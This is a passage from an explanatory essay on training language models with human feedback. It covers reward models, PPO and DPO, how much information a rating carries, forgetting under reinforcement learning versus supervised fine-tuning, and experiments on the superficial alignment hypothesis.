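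The policy learns only from answers it produces. A kind of answer with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in any given round would probably never have appeared in OpenAI's 256,000 rounds, unless training on related answers had first made it more likely.

A value model is necessary because the reward model gives a usable score only at the end of an answer. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) tested standard reward models on pairs of answers. The models scored the preferred answer higher 84% to 94% of the time at the last token, but only 48% to 60% of the time halfway through. Training the intermediate scores to predict the final one let Nikulkov use the same network as both reward model and value model, which cut peak memory by 27% and the time per step by 19%. The Bradley-Terry loss is still the standard way to train a reward model, and Nikulkov calls PPO the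 most common algorithm for using one.

### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to train on ratings without a separate reward model or any sampling during training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) starts from the same optimum and solves it for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

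In the three-answer example with $\beta=1$, the first term comes to −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97. The rewards were 0, 1 and 2, so each figure is too low by $\log Z$, which is 1.03, but the gaps are right. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the gaps. Since $Z(x)$ is the same for every answer to a prompt, it cancels when one score is subtracted from another, and the reward-model loss becomes a loss for the policy itself:

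$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\log m_w-\beta\log m_l\big)$$

Here $m_w$ is the policy's probability for the preferred answer divided by the reference model's, and $m_l$ is the same ratio for the rejected answer.

Training with DPO looks much like SFT on pairs. Each step raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and makes larger updates for pairs that the policy currently orders wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without that weighting. With models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and answering single questions.

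The DPO loss constrains only the ratio between the probabilities of the two answers in each pair. If training halves the probability of the preferred answer and divides that of the rejected one by ten, the loss falls, even though the model now gives the preferred answer less often. The lost probability goes to answers that no rater has compared. PPO would sample and score these answers once they became common, but standard DPO doesn't generate answers during training.

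### What comparisons leave open

$Z(x)$ cancels because predicted preferences depend only on the differences between answers' scores. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding the same number to the scores of all answers to a prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the optimal policy. Scores of −10, −9 and −8, for example, fit the ratings as well as 0, 1 and 2. A developer who needs a zero point therefore has to choose one. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the raters' own demonstrations averaged zero.

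Comparisons can't show that every answer to a prompt is bad. A rater who thinks two pieces of medical advice are both dangerous can still only mark one as better. Collecting more comparisons of the same answers does not help. Someone has to add a better answer or judge each answer on its own.

The size of the gap between two answers' scores reflects how reliably raters choose one over the other, not how much the difference matters to them. In the scoring scheme described earlier, a wrong answer loses three times as many points as a right one gains, so a model should answer only when it is more than 75% confident. Suppose raters can check every answer, and 99 in 100 prefer a right answer to "I don't know" and "I don't know" to a wrong answer. Both gaps are then 4.6, so answering has a higher expected score than "I don't know" whenever the model is more than 50% confident. Raters who consider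 a wrong answer three times as bad as a right one is good would have made the same choices, so the scores would not reflect that opinion.

### Going beyond the people who wrote the examples

SFT trains a model to imitate what people wrote, including their poor work. Stiennon and colleagues pointed out that its loss also doesn't distinguish between inventing a fact and choosing a different synonym. People comparing two answers only need to recognise the better one, as they did with the robot's backflips.

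An early test of this with language models used Reddit posts whose writers had added a short summary, known as a TL;DR. Stiennon and colleagues selected 123,169 posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens and fine-tuned GPT-3-style models to imitate the summaries. They then gathered about 65,000 comparisons, trained reward models on them and ran PPO. Raters preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the posters' own 61% of the time. They preferred the summaries of a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate the posters, 43% of the time.

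One man was nervous about the first date of his life, but he summarised his post as a first date "after 3 years in a relationship". The 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on ratings wrote in its summary that he was going on his first ever date the next day, would be cycling to the beach, and wanted tips on what to do and bring.

The trained models wrote longer summaries, which explained part of their advantage. Raters still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries to the posters' about 65% of the time after a correction for length. They gave full marks for overall quality to 45% of that model's summaries, compared with 23% of the posters' and 20% of the same-sized imitation model's.

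This is good evidence that ratings can make a model better than its demonstrators, but the demonstrators were easy to beat. People write a TL;DR quickly, for strangers, while the raters worked from detailed instructions about what makes a good summary. On news articles, which the models had not been trained to summarise, their summaries were nearly as good as the reference summaries.

The formula for the optimum explains how this can happen. A model that has learned from thousands of writers gives some probability to summaries better than most of those writers would produce, just as the reference model in the example gave C a 20% chance. Training on the ratings makes these summaries common. This works only if raters can tell which answers are better.

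### Why a reward model helps at all

Because DPO can fit the policy directly to the ratings, training a reward model and then training the policy against it seems unnecessary. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that both methods lead to the same policy under ideal conditions, where the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of scoring rules and training finds the exact optimum. The answers the model samples during training add no new human judgement, and passing the ratings through a reward model can only lose information.

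In practice, training a reward model first still worked better than training directly on the ratings. Swamy and colleagues trained open Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, and used the DPO loss for both methods to rule out differences between algorithms. The direct method trained on the pairs that people had rated. In the other method, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model trained on the same ratings ranked them, and the best and worst formed a new pair for training. With GPT-4o as the judge, the reward-model method led by about 10 to 12 percentage points, and the gap stayed roughly constant when the researchers used only a fraction of the ratings.

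The researchers tested several explanations for the gap. Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely helped, so extra practice did not fully explain it. The gap also remained when the pairs covered a much narrower range of summaries. The best-supported explanation was that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, so a model can learn to judge from fewer examples. In a maze, a few comparisons may be enough to teach a model that reaching the exit without crossing a wall is good, but a policy needs to know the right turn at every junction. Once a reward model has learned the simple rule, reinforcement learning can find the turns by trial and error.

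Swamy and colleagues predicted that the advantage would disappear where judging is no simpler than writing. With two-word summaries, it shrank to about one point. They found no advantage when they replaced the preferences with ROUGE-L, a measure of how closely a summary's wording follows one reference text. Judging by ROUGE-L requires knowing the reference, and anyone who knows it can copy it out.

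These results support the explanation, but they all come from summarisation with fairly small models. Two-word summaries also leave little room for any method to improve them. If the explanation is right, judging is easier than writing for networks as well as for people, and reward models depend on this difference, as raters did when they improved on the Reddit posters.

### Does practice on its own answers protect what a model knows?

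Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on demonstrations can damage a model's existing knowledge. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that reinforcement learning does much less damage. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. At the same performance on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning kept nearly all their scores on unrelated benchmarks, while those trained by SFT lost a substantial part.

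Their explanation is that a new task usually has many correct solutions, and reinforcement learning tends to find one close to the original model. Suppose that in the three-answer example B and C are both correct and A is wrong. A model that drops A and keeps B and C in their original proportions gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Its KL divergence from the reference is 0.69, and Shenfeld and colleagues prove that no other model that is always right is closer to the reference. If the person who wrote the demonstrations always chose C, a model that imitates them perfectly has a divergence of 1.61, more than twice as large, and is no more accurate.

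The researchers measured how well this distance predicts forgetting in a small network that had learned to classify pictures of clothing and handwritten digits. They trained it further to tell even digits from odd ones, counting any even digit as a correct answer for an even image. The KL divergence on the digit task explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, whichever training method they used. In the language models the figure was 71%. Both figures use $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, which averages over the old model's outputs. The opposite direction, used in the RLHF penalty, explained 93% in the small network.

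SFT caused little forgetting when the examples were close enough to the original model's own outputs. For the digit task, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the set of correct labels closest to those outputs, and SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. SFT on answers from a model trained with reinforcement learning also matched that model's balance between learning and forgetting.

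Chen and colleagues reached a similar result with Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models of up to 8 billion parameters. Removing the KL penalty made little difference in most of their runs, so the penalty was not what protected the older skills. For SFT, sampling fresh answers at the start of each pass through the data reduced forgetting substantially, but sampling correct answers once from the starting model was not enough.

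In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) dispute the idea that a model's own samples are what matters. They trained small models to match a larger teacher's probabilities for every token. They independently varied the source of the answers used for this comparison, the direction of the KL divergence between the two models, and the learning rate (the size of the training steps). At the lower learning rate, average scores on seven other benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points. At a rate five times higher, they fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points. The source of the answers had little effect by comparison, though using the small models' own answers did help on harder versions of an arithmetic puzzle.

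The two sets of findings are easier to reconcile if the target of training matters more than the source of the text. In the experiments by Piskorz and colleagues, the teacher set the target for every token, so the student had to copy arbitrary choices of wording no matter who had written the answer. A right-or-wrong reward does not constrain those choices. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) supports this reading with a proof that, except in special cases, models drift further than the task requires when they practise on their own answers but learn token by token from a copy of themselves with extra context. In *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026), a simple linear classifier forgot earlier tasks even when every demonstration was correct, because training also fitted their style.

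Distance from the original model is also an incomplete explanation. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) reports two training runs that drifted almost equally far by another measure of distance, yet one kept 83% of its earlier performance and the other 95%. The experiment was small, but its result fits Kaplan and colleagues' finding that the damage from new facts depended on which old facts they resembled.

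None of these experiments used human ratings as the reward. This matters because a reward model trained on ratings does not score all correct answers equally. It may give longer or more polite ones higher scores, and so pull the policy away from the reference model over style. InstructGPT was trained on its own samples with a KL penalty, but Ouyang and colleagues still found that it got worse at reading comprehension and translating French into English. They recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning stage.

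## How much information does a human label carry?

Information theory gives a way to measure how much a label can hold. The unit is the bit, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. An outcome with probability $p$ carries $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so surprising outcomes carry more. The average over all possible outcomes is the entropy:

$$H=\sum_i p_i\log_2\frac{1}{p_i}$$

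When a rater picks the better of two answers, the choice carries 1 bit of information if nobody could have predicted it. If a reward model gave one answer a 95% chance of winning, choosing that answer carries 0.07 bits and choosing the other carries 4.3, for an average of 0.29. A choice between two options can never average more than 1 bit, however long the rater thought about it.

With $N$ possible outcomes the ceiling is $\log_2 N$. A rater can put $K$ answers in $K!$ different orders, so rankings hold more:

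| Label | Possible outcomes | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Better of two answers | 2 | 1 bit |
| Better, worse or equal | 3 | 1.6 bits |
| Five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better" | 5 | 2.3 bits |
| Ranking of four answers | 24 | 4.6 bits |
| Ranking of nine answers | 362,880 | 18.5 bits |

A ranking of four answers contains six pairwise comparisons but fewer than 6 bits, because a rater who puts A above B and B above C has already put A above C. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 comparisons but only 18.5 bits.

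InstructGPT's 33,207 rankings could hold at most 152,000 bits (19 kilobytes) if each covered four answers, or 77 kilobytes if each covered nine. Counting ties, which OpenAI discarded, would raise both figures somewhat. The largest GPT-3 takes up 350 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, more than four million times the 77-kilobyte figure.

### What disagreement takes away

Real comparisons carry less information than the maximum because raters make mistakes. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to answer questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" using a text-based web browser. Raters compared pairs of answers, each with its references. Two raters agreed 73% of the time, and a rater and a researcher agreed 74% of the time.

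To turn agreement into bits, assume that every pair has one right verdict, that each rater reaches it with the same probability $q$, and that raters err independently. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$q^2+(1-q)^2=0.73\quad\Rightarrow\quad q\approx 0.84$$

If both verdicts were equally likely beforehand, a single rating carries $1-H(0.84)$, or about 0.36 bit, of information about the right one. Each additional rating of the same pair adds less information. Under the same assumptions, three ratings of one pair carry 0.71 bit in total, while one rating of each of three pairs carries 1.09 bits. This is an argument for OpenAI's practice of having most comparisons judged by only one rater.

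None of the assumptions is quite true. For example, pairs differ in difficulty. Suppose 46% of them are so clear that everyone agrees, and raters toss a coin for the rest. Raters still agree 73% of the time, but a label now carries 0.46 bit on average if the learner can tell the clear pairs from the others. Any other spread of difficulty gives a figure between 0.36 and 0.46, so assuming equal difficulty affects the result fairly little.

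Shared errors matter more, because if a confident tone fools both raters, they agree on the wrong verdict and the high agreement rate hides the lost information. Sometimes there is no single right verdict, and a dissenting vote records a different preference rather than a mistake. The formula also ignores that Nakano and colleagues counted a neutral vote against a non-neutral one as half an agreement.

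InstructGPT's separate group of raters, who had supplied no training data, agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, although they had not taken the screening test. The same calculation gives 0.44 bit per comparison. If noise reduces the information in a ranking by the same proportion as in a WebGPT comparison, which is only a guess, InstructGPT's rankings held between 7 and 28 kilobytes.

### Ten minutes for a third of a bit

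Raters took about ten minutes on average to compare two WebGPT answers. In the full procedure, the rater read both answers, judged how trustworthy their references were, and marked how well the references supported each claim. The rater then compared the answers on several criteria before giving an overall verdict on a five-point scale. Most of these steps were usually optional.

Nakano and colleagues used only the verdict for training and merged "much better" with "better", leaving three outcomes. They also tried training the reward model to predict some of the other annotations, but its accuracy did not improve significantly. InstructGPT's raters scored each answer from 1 to 7 and ticked boxes for faults such as harmful advice, but the reward model's loss used only the ranking.

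The WebGPT project collected 21,548 comparisons. At 0.36 bit each, they come to just under one kilobyte for roughly 3,600 hours of work.

### Why a written answer carries more, and what the extra bits are about

A WebGPT demonstration took about 15 minutes and carried far more information. Dividing the SFT loss by $\log 2$ (0.693) gives the number of bits in a rater's answer, relative to what the model expected. In the earlier Benedict example, the model gave "Hubbard" a probability of 2%, so that token alone carried 5.6 bits, more than a ranking of four answers.

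InstructGPT's demonstrations averaged 38 tokens on prompts that raters had written and 88 on customers' prompts. If the model gave each token in a demonstration a probability of a quarter, each would carry 2 bits, and the averages would be 76 and 176 bits. A rater who wrote a 100-token answer in 15 minutes would then provide 200 bits, or 800 bits an hour, while comparisons provide about two bits an hour.

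The two rates measure different things, however, because the rate for comparisons counts only information about a shared judgement, while the rate for demonstrations counts every choice of word. The rater who illustrated "serendipity" wrote about running into Margaret. If a thousand names would have done as well, the choice of that name accounts for 10 bits, and those bits carry no information about serendipity or following instructions. A second rater would have picked another name and written a different sentence. The two would share only the decision to write one sentence using the word correctly, which may amount to just a few bits.

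Some of the extra bits are valuable, such as those that spell out "vagus nerve", but the loss does not distinguish them from incidental ones, such as the name "Margaret".

### One bit per answer in reinforcement learning

Training methods differ in the same way as labels. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from a company that Schulman had joined, makes the argument for policy-gradient methods, the family that includes PPO. In its simplest form, the update for an answer $y$ with reward $R(y)$ is

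$$R(y)\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Each term in the sum is the change in the parameters that would make one token of the answer more probable. The policy generated those tokens, so they add no new information about the task. Only the reward comes from outside, and it is a single number that multiplies every term. A reward that only marks the answer right or wrong carries at most 1 bit, however long the answer is. It carries less when the result is predictable. A model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts gets 0.08 bit per attempt, and one that never succeeds gets none. Supervised learning gets information from every token, so on answers thousands of tokens long it gets roughly a thousand times as much per token.

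If training provides so little information, a small change to the model should be enough to store it. Thinking Machines tested this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model and trains a small set of added parameters. At one bit per attempt, about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each provide at most 320,000 bits. The smallest standard LoRA for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model has 3 million parameters, and it learned as well as full training did. By the same count, the 5.3 million attempts used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, supplied about two-thirds of a megabyte.

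Three million parameters leave so much room that this was a gentle test. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, made a much harder one by designing adapters that can shrink to a single number. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, starting from 76% accuracy:

| Trained parameters | Reinforcement learning | SFT |
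|---|---|---|
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Thirteen parameters take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. The run scored about 90,000 answers, so the rewards could have delivered up to 90,000 bits, but a 208-bit update was enough for most of the improvement. Training may therefore use far less than the maximum of one bit per answer.

Morris and colleagues explain SFT's weaker result by noting that a demonstration mixes relevant and irrelevant detail, and the model has to store both. In reinforcement learning, features that correlate with success are rewarded repeatedly over many samples, while the effects of other features cancel out.

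I would not read too much into the 15-point gain, and neither should

 readers, because the same paper lists the untrained model at 88.2% on GSM8K in results taken from another group. Part of the gain may come from learning how to present an answer. Qwen models may also have met similar problems in pretraining, and Llama models needed larger updates. The effect does extend to harder problems, though. On a set called MATH500, 13 parameters raised the model's score from 64.6% to 74.6%, and training all 7.6 billion raised it to 78.2%.

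A much simpler test isolates the difference in how much information each kind of feedback supplies. *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* describes 60 training runs in which a model had to memorise a random number between 1 and $N$. Showing the model the number provides all $\log_2 N$ bits at once. If it is told only "right" or "wrong", each wrong guess rules out one candidate. With a thousand candidates, it needs about 500 guesses on average, even if it never repeats one. The blog post reports that the results scaled as predicted.

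Reinforcement learning nevertheless improves language models quickly, sometimes within ten training steps. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, argues that this is because the reward carries only information about success at the task, while nearly all the information in next-token prediction is about other things. As evidence, the essay claims that SFT on a model's own successful answers tends to work less well than reinforcement learning, although it supplies far more bits. The essay gives no measurements for this claim, and it assumes that the reward is exactly what the developer wants, which is not true of a reward learned from ratings.

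The one-bit figure is also a convention. *sft v rl* (2025) points out that with a reward for every token, the information could grow with the length of the answer. A reward model's score is a number on a continuous scale, so it can also carry more than one bit, but no person supplies the extra information at the time of scoring.

### How a reward model stretches a few labels

A reward model can score answers that no rater has seen, because training it on one rated pair also changes its scores for similar answers to other prompts.

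If we start with a million equally plausible rules for what raters like, picking out one takes 20 bits. One such rule might favour short answers except when the user asks for detail. Error-free comparisons could find the right rule in 20 steps if each were chosen to halve the list. At 0.36 bit per comparison, it would take at least 55. The reward model can then apply the rule to any number of answers without taking more human time.

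The reward model's scores extend the raters' judgement to new answers without adding to it. If two rules fit all the ratings equally well, another million scores won't show which one the raters had in mind, and if the model has learned the wrong one, every score repeats the mistake. The raters also don't supply the candidate rules. A pretrained network starts out able to learn some rules far more easily than others, which is a large part of why so few labels are enough.

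WebGPT shows that a small amount of label information can improve a model's answers. Its reward models learned from about 16,000 comparisons, which hold about 700 bytes in total at 0.36 bit each. When the largest SFT model wrote 64 answers and the reward model picked one, raters preferred that answer to the SFT model's ordinary answer 68% of the time, and to the demonstrators' own answers 56% of the time.

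### Asking better questions

Developers can also try to get more from each minute of a rater's time. *Beyond Labels* (Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of question for teaching a simple classifier whether a word has a positive or negative connotation. The first asked for a label on one word. The second showed four words and asked for the most positive (or most negative) one and its label. The third asked for a ranking of all four, with a line between the positive and negative words. Four words can be ranked in 24 orders and the line can go in five places, so this third question has 120 possible answers and each answer can carry up to 6.9 bits.

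The algorithm also chose which words to ask about. It kept a range of plausible classifiers and picked words they disagreed on, avoiding neutral words such as "table", where people's answers are mostly noise.

| Question | Most it can carry | Time per question | Questions to reach 75% accuracy | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 1 bit | 4.4 s | 1,310 | 95 min |
| Select from four and label | 3 bits | 6.5 s | 468 | 51 min |
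| Rank four and draw the line | 6.9 bits | 17.3 s | 191 | 55 min |

The last column is the time per question multiplied by the number of questions. Ranking cut the number of questions by 85%, but each ranking took so much longer that selecting one word was slightly faster overall. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues therefore propose choosing questions by expected bits per second. For their interface, ranking ten words at a time was best, and they report that choosing questions this way cut the total time by more than 57% compared with labels alone.

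The response times came from real participants, but the answers came from simulated raters based on earlier human scores, and the classifier had only 301 parameters. A word takes a moment to read, but with long answers from a language model, reading probably takes up most of the time, which favours rankings. For each answer read, a comparison yields at most half a bit, a ranking of four at most 1.1 bits and a ranking of nine at most 2.1. Ouyang and colleagues adopted rankings for a similar reason, to collect comparisons faster. The advantage shrinks if raters struggle to order nine answers of similar quality, since the extra bits are then mostly noise. Raters can also provide more information from the same reading by writing down their criteria.

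## Does human feedback add knowledge or bring out what is already there?

InstructGPT's rankings held only a few kilobytes of information, so most of the model's ability must have come from pretraining. Researchers call bringing out such ability "elicitation" and disagree about how much of training with human feedback it explains.

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining", while alignment (the paper's term for SFT and RLHF) teaches it which formats to use with people. If this is right, a rather small set of examples should be enough to turn a base model into an assistant.

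### A thousand examples

The researchers collected 1,000 prompts with answers. They took 750 from websites, mostly highly rated answers on Stack Exchange and how-to articles from wikiHow. They wrote another 200 answers themselves, in the even tone of a helpful assistant, and adapted 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. Then they fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on the set with ordinary SFT, without preference ratings or reinforcement learning.

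Crowd workers compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other systems on 300 new prompts. They judged LIMA's answer equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, so GPT-4 still won more than half of the comparisons. They judged LIMA's answer equal to or better than that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65% of cases. LIMA also did better than a copy of the same base model fine-tuned on the 52,000 Alpaca examples.

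LIMA could hold a coherent conversation even though none of its 1,000 training examples was one, and adding 30 dialogues to the training data made its conversations much better. Thirty dialogues can hardly teach a network how conversation works, so this is good evidence that fine-tuning brought out an ability the model already had. LIMA was weaker at refusing harmful requests. Thirteen of its training examples showed the assistant declining such a request in whole or in part, and LIMA responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, including only six of the ten with malicious intent.

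### A prompt in place of training

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) put general instructions and three worked examples, 1,011 tokens in all, before every question and did not change the model's parameters. The example answers were written in the style of a chatbot. They opened by engaging with the question, used numbered points where that made sense, and closed with a friendly summary.

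GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored the answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and safety. The 70-billion-parameter base version of Llama 2 averaged 3.33 with a bare template and 4.74 with the full prompt, slightly above the 4.67 of the chat version, which Meta had trained with SFT and RLHF. The weaker 7-billion-parameter base model scored 4.33 with the full prompt, below its chat version's 4.47. With plainly written examples, it scored only 3.18. Much of the score therefore depended on how the examples and instructions presented an assistant.

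The three examples are also demonstrations, but they reach the model through its prompt instead of its parameters. The experiment therefore shows that a strong base model needs very little human input to behave like an assistant, not that it needs none.

Lin and colleagues also looked for where training had changed the model. They had a Llama 2 chat model answer 1,000 questions and checked how the base model ranked each token, given the question and the answer so far. The base model ranked the token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens that changed most were words such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry", and most of the changes came early in an answer. When the answer to one question was "Chihuahua", the base model's predictions matched that word and the dog's weight and length.

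Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because RLHF only reweights the reference model's probabilities. The test also made agreement easier by having the base model continue the chat model's text at every step. Almost any natural continuation of "Thank you for asking! The" is an answer, but the base model might never have written that opening on its own.

### What a copy of ChatGPT picks up

In 2023 many developers fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers instead of using human raters. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested what models learn this way by fine-tuning models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT output, much of it from conversations that users had posted online.

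The copies looked excellent at first. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. On questions that ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model also gave a list 13% of the time and the copy 81% of the time, close to the 83% for ChatGPT when asked the same question again.

Training on ChatGPT data did not make the copies more accurate. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 20 before this training and 15 after it, while ChatGPT scored 31. The copies also did no better on coding or on a broad test of academic knowledge. Adding more ChatGPT data did not help, but using a larger base model did. When asked how one reinforcement learning algorithm improves on another, ChatGPT and the copy both wrote an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct while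 the copy's was wrong throughout.

This supports half of the hypothesis, since the examples passed on little besides format. It also weakens the evidence for the other half. LIMA's 43% came from crowd workers comparing answers, and Gudibande and colleagues found that such workers easily miss errors in confident, well-organised answers.

Narrow imitation worked much better. Training the same model on 6,000 short questions and answers that ChatGPT generated in the style of Natural Questions raised its score from 20 to 27. The researchers don't establish whether the model learned new facts or just got better at giving short answers it could already have produced. The earlier finding that practice on half-known facts makes them easier to recall suggests that at least part of the gain came from bringing out what the model already knew.

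### Reasoning keeps improving after the format is right

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, replaced preference judgements with tests that have right answers. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on growing numbers of examples, up to 10,000, for mathematics, coding, instruction-following and questions that take several steps. The score $P$ followed a power law in the number of examples $D$:

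$$P\propto D^{1/b}$$

If $b$ were, say, 5, each tenfold increase in the number of examples would multiply the score by $10^{1/5}$, or about 1.6. The curve must flatten somewhere below 100%, but the researchers saw steady gains well past LIMA's 1,000 examples.

They then had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of mistake. Formatting errors had mostly stopped falling after 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling up to the full training set of 7,500 mathematics problems.

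Their clearest result comes from comparing two versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, each fine-tuned on 1,000 examples. The version trained on the LIMA dataset solved 14.7% of the school-level math problems in GSM8K, while the one trained on GSM8K's own problems solved 46.5%. But when GPT-4o judged which response to those problems was better, it chose the LIMA version 84.4% of the time and the more accurate version 0.24% of the time, so a preference test of this kind can strongly favor the less capable model.

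Raghavendra and colleagues call the hypothesis an over-simplification at best, but the version they criticize is stronger than the original. In their version, a model learns its knowledge "entirely" in pretraining and a few examples "saturate" its performance. Zhou and colleagues wrote "almost entirely" and claimed only that a small set of examples could tune a model sufficiently. Improvement with more examples also doesn't prove that the examples supplied the skill, because, as Raghavendra and colleagues acknowledge, the model may be learning to apply reasoning it already has.

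### Teaching a model the news

The same researchers tested whether fine-tuning can add facts that pretraining could not have supplied. They listed 100 news events from after March 2023, when the model's pretraining data ended, and wrote a direct question and a multi-step question about each. One direct question was which artist had the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify (Miley Cyrus). The matching multi-step question was who that artist's father is (Billy Ray Cyrus). Answering that requires knowing both the news and an older fact.

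They used questions containing no recent news to compare the base model with a version they had first trained to reason in steps. The table gives the percentage of questions each model got right.

| Model and question | Before learning the news | After fine-tuning on the news | With the event in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, direct | 8 | 65 | 49 |
| Reasoning-trained model, direct | 32 | 81 | 86 |
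| Base model, multi-step | 12 | 37 | 34 |
| Reasoning-trained model, multi-step | 27 | 55 | 71 |

The fine-tuning data consisted of the direct questions, so the scores of 65 and 81 mostly measure memorisation. The multi-step scores are more informative. Fine-tuning raised them by 25 points for the base model and 28 for the other model. This is clear evidence that SFT can add a fact the model can then use.

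Raghavendra and colleagues also conclude that training in reasoning helps a model absorb new knowledge. Their fine-tuning results give little support for this, because the reasoning-trained model already had most of its lead before it learned any news. When the event was described in the prompt, that model gained 44 points, compared with 22 for the model without reasoning training, so the training clearly helped it use information in the prompt.

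### How much can the last layer do?

A language model's final step multiplies an internal vector $h$ by a matrix $W$ to get a score for every token. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, froze everything that produces $h$ and trained only a correction to the matrix:

$$z=(W+\Delta W)\,h$$

They trained $\Delta W$ to match the token probabilities of a Llama 2 chat model. The correction can change which words the base model picks but not what it works out beforehand, so they define whatever it recovers as superficial. These are their results for the 13-billion-parameter model:

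| Test | Base model | Base model with corrected last layer | Chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics solved | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% |
| Harmful responses to harmful requests | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Answers both true and informative | 23% | 55% | 71% |

The correction recovered all of the improvement in safety, but only 58% of the improvement in mathematics, averaged across the two model sizes tested.

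One problem asked for the total cost of pastries at $204, $160 and $330. The corrected model laid out the same steps as the chat model but gave a total of $894 instead of $694. For the first digit, the base model's top choice was 8 and the chat model's was 6. By the token count that Lin and colleagues used, this change is no larger than adding a "However", even though it determines whether the answer is right. A small share of changed tokens is therefore weak evidence that training changed little of importance.

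Even superficial behaviour needs a source, such as an example that shows it. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a base model on LIMA's examples, the share of harmful responses went from 80% to 82%. Giving the same base model a prompt with three examples, one of which showed a careful response to a question about torturing a friend, cut the share to 5%.

The behaviour is also easy to lose. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter chat model on a dataset that altered its identity raised its rate of harmful responses from 0% to 96%. Adding back a correction extracted from the original chat model lowered the rate to 8%.

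### Measuring what is missing by the length of a program

Much of this dispute is about what "superficial" means. One group defines it by a small set of examples, another by a prompt, and a third by a single layer. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) measures all of these by how long a program has to be to reach a given score on a task when it can use the model.

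A task $T$ consists of possible inputs, how likely each one is, and a rule for scoring answers. Let $P$ be a program, $\theta$ the model's parameters and $\delta$ the target score. The task's complexity given the model is the length of the shortest program that reaches the target:

$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_P\{\,\text{length}(P):\ \text{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\,\}$$

A program that solves 90% of school word problems without using a pretrained model would presumably have to be very long, because it would need to handle English as well as arithmetic. With a model, a prompt and a few lines of code might be enough. The researchers define the information a model holds about a task as the difference between these two lengths. They restate the hypothesis as the claim that many useful tasks need a long program without a pretrained model but only a short one with it.

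Nobody can calculate the shortest program in general, but any program that reaches the target shows that the shortest is no longer than that. Vergara-Browne and colleagues wrote theirs in Python. They counted the script and any data or weights stored with it, but not the standard libraries, the running time or the effort of finding the program. They built programs in three ways:

| What the program stores | What it does with the model | Where it usually worked best |
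|---|---|---|
| A compressed prompt | Puts the prompt in front of each question | Shortest programs |
| Compressed training examples | Fine-tunes the model on them, then answers | Medium lengths |
| Trained adapter weights | Adds them to the model, then answers | Longest programs |

The model itself compresses the examples, so text it predicts well takes up almost no space. Storing the examples often takes less space than storing the changes they cause in the model's parameters. The researchers' largest dataset came to about 30 million bits, while storing even one bit per parameter of their smallest model would take 3 billion.

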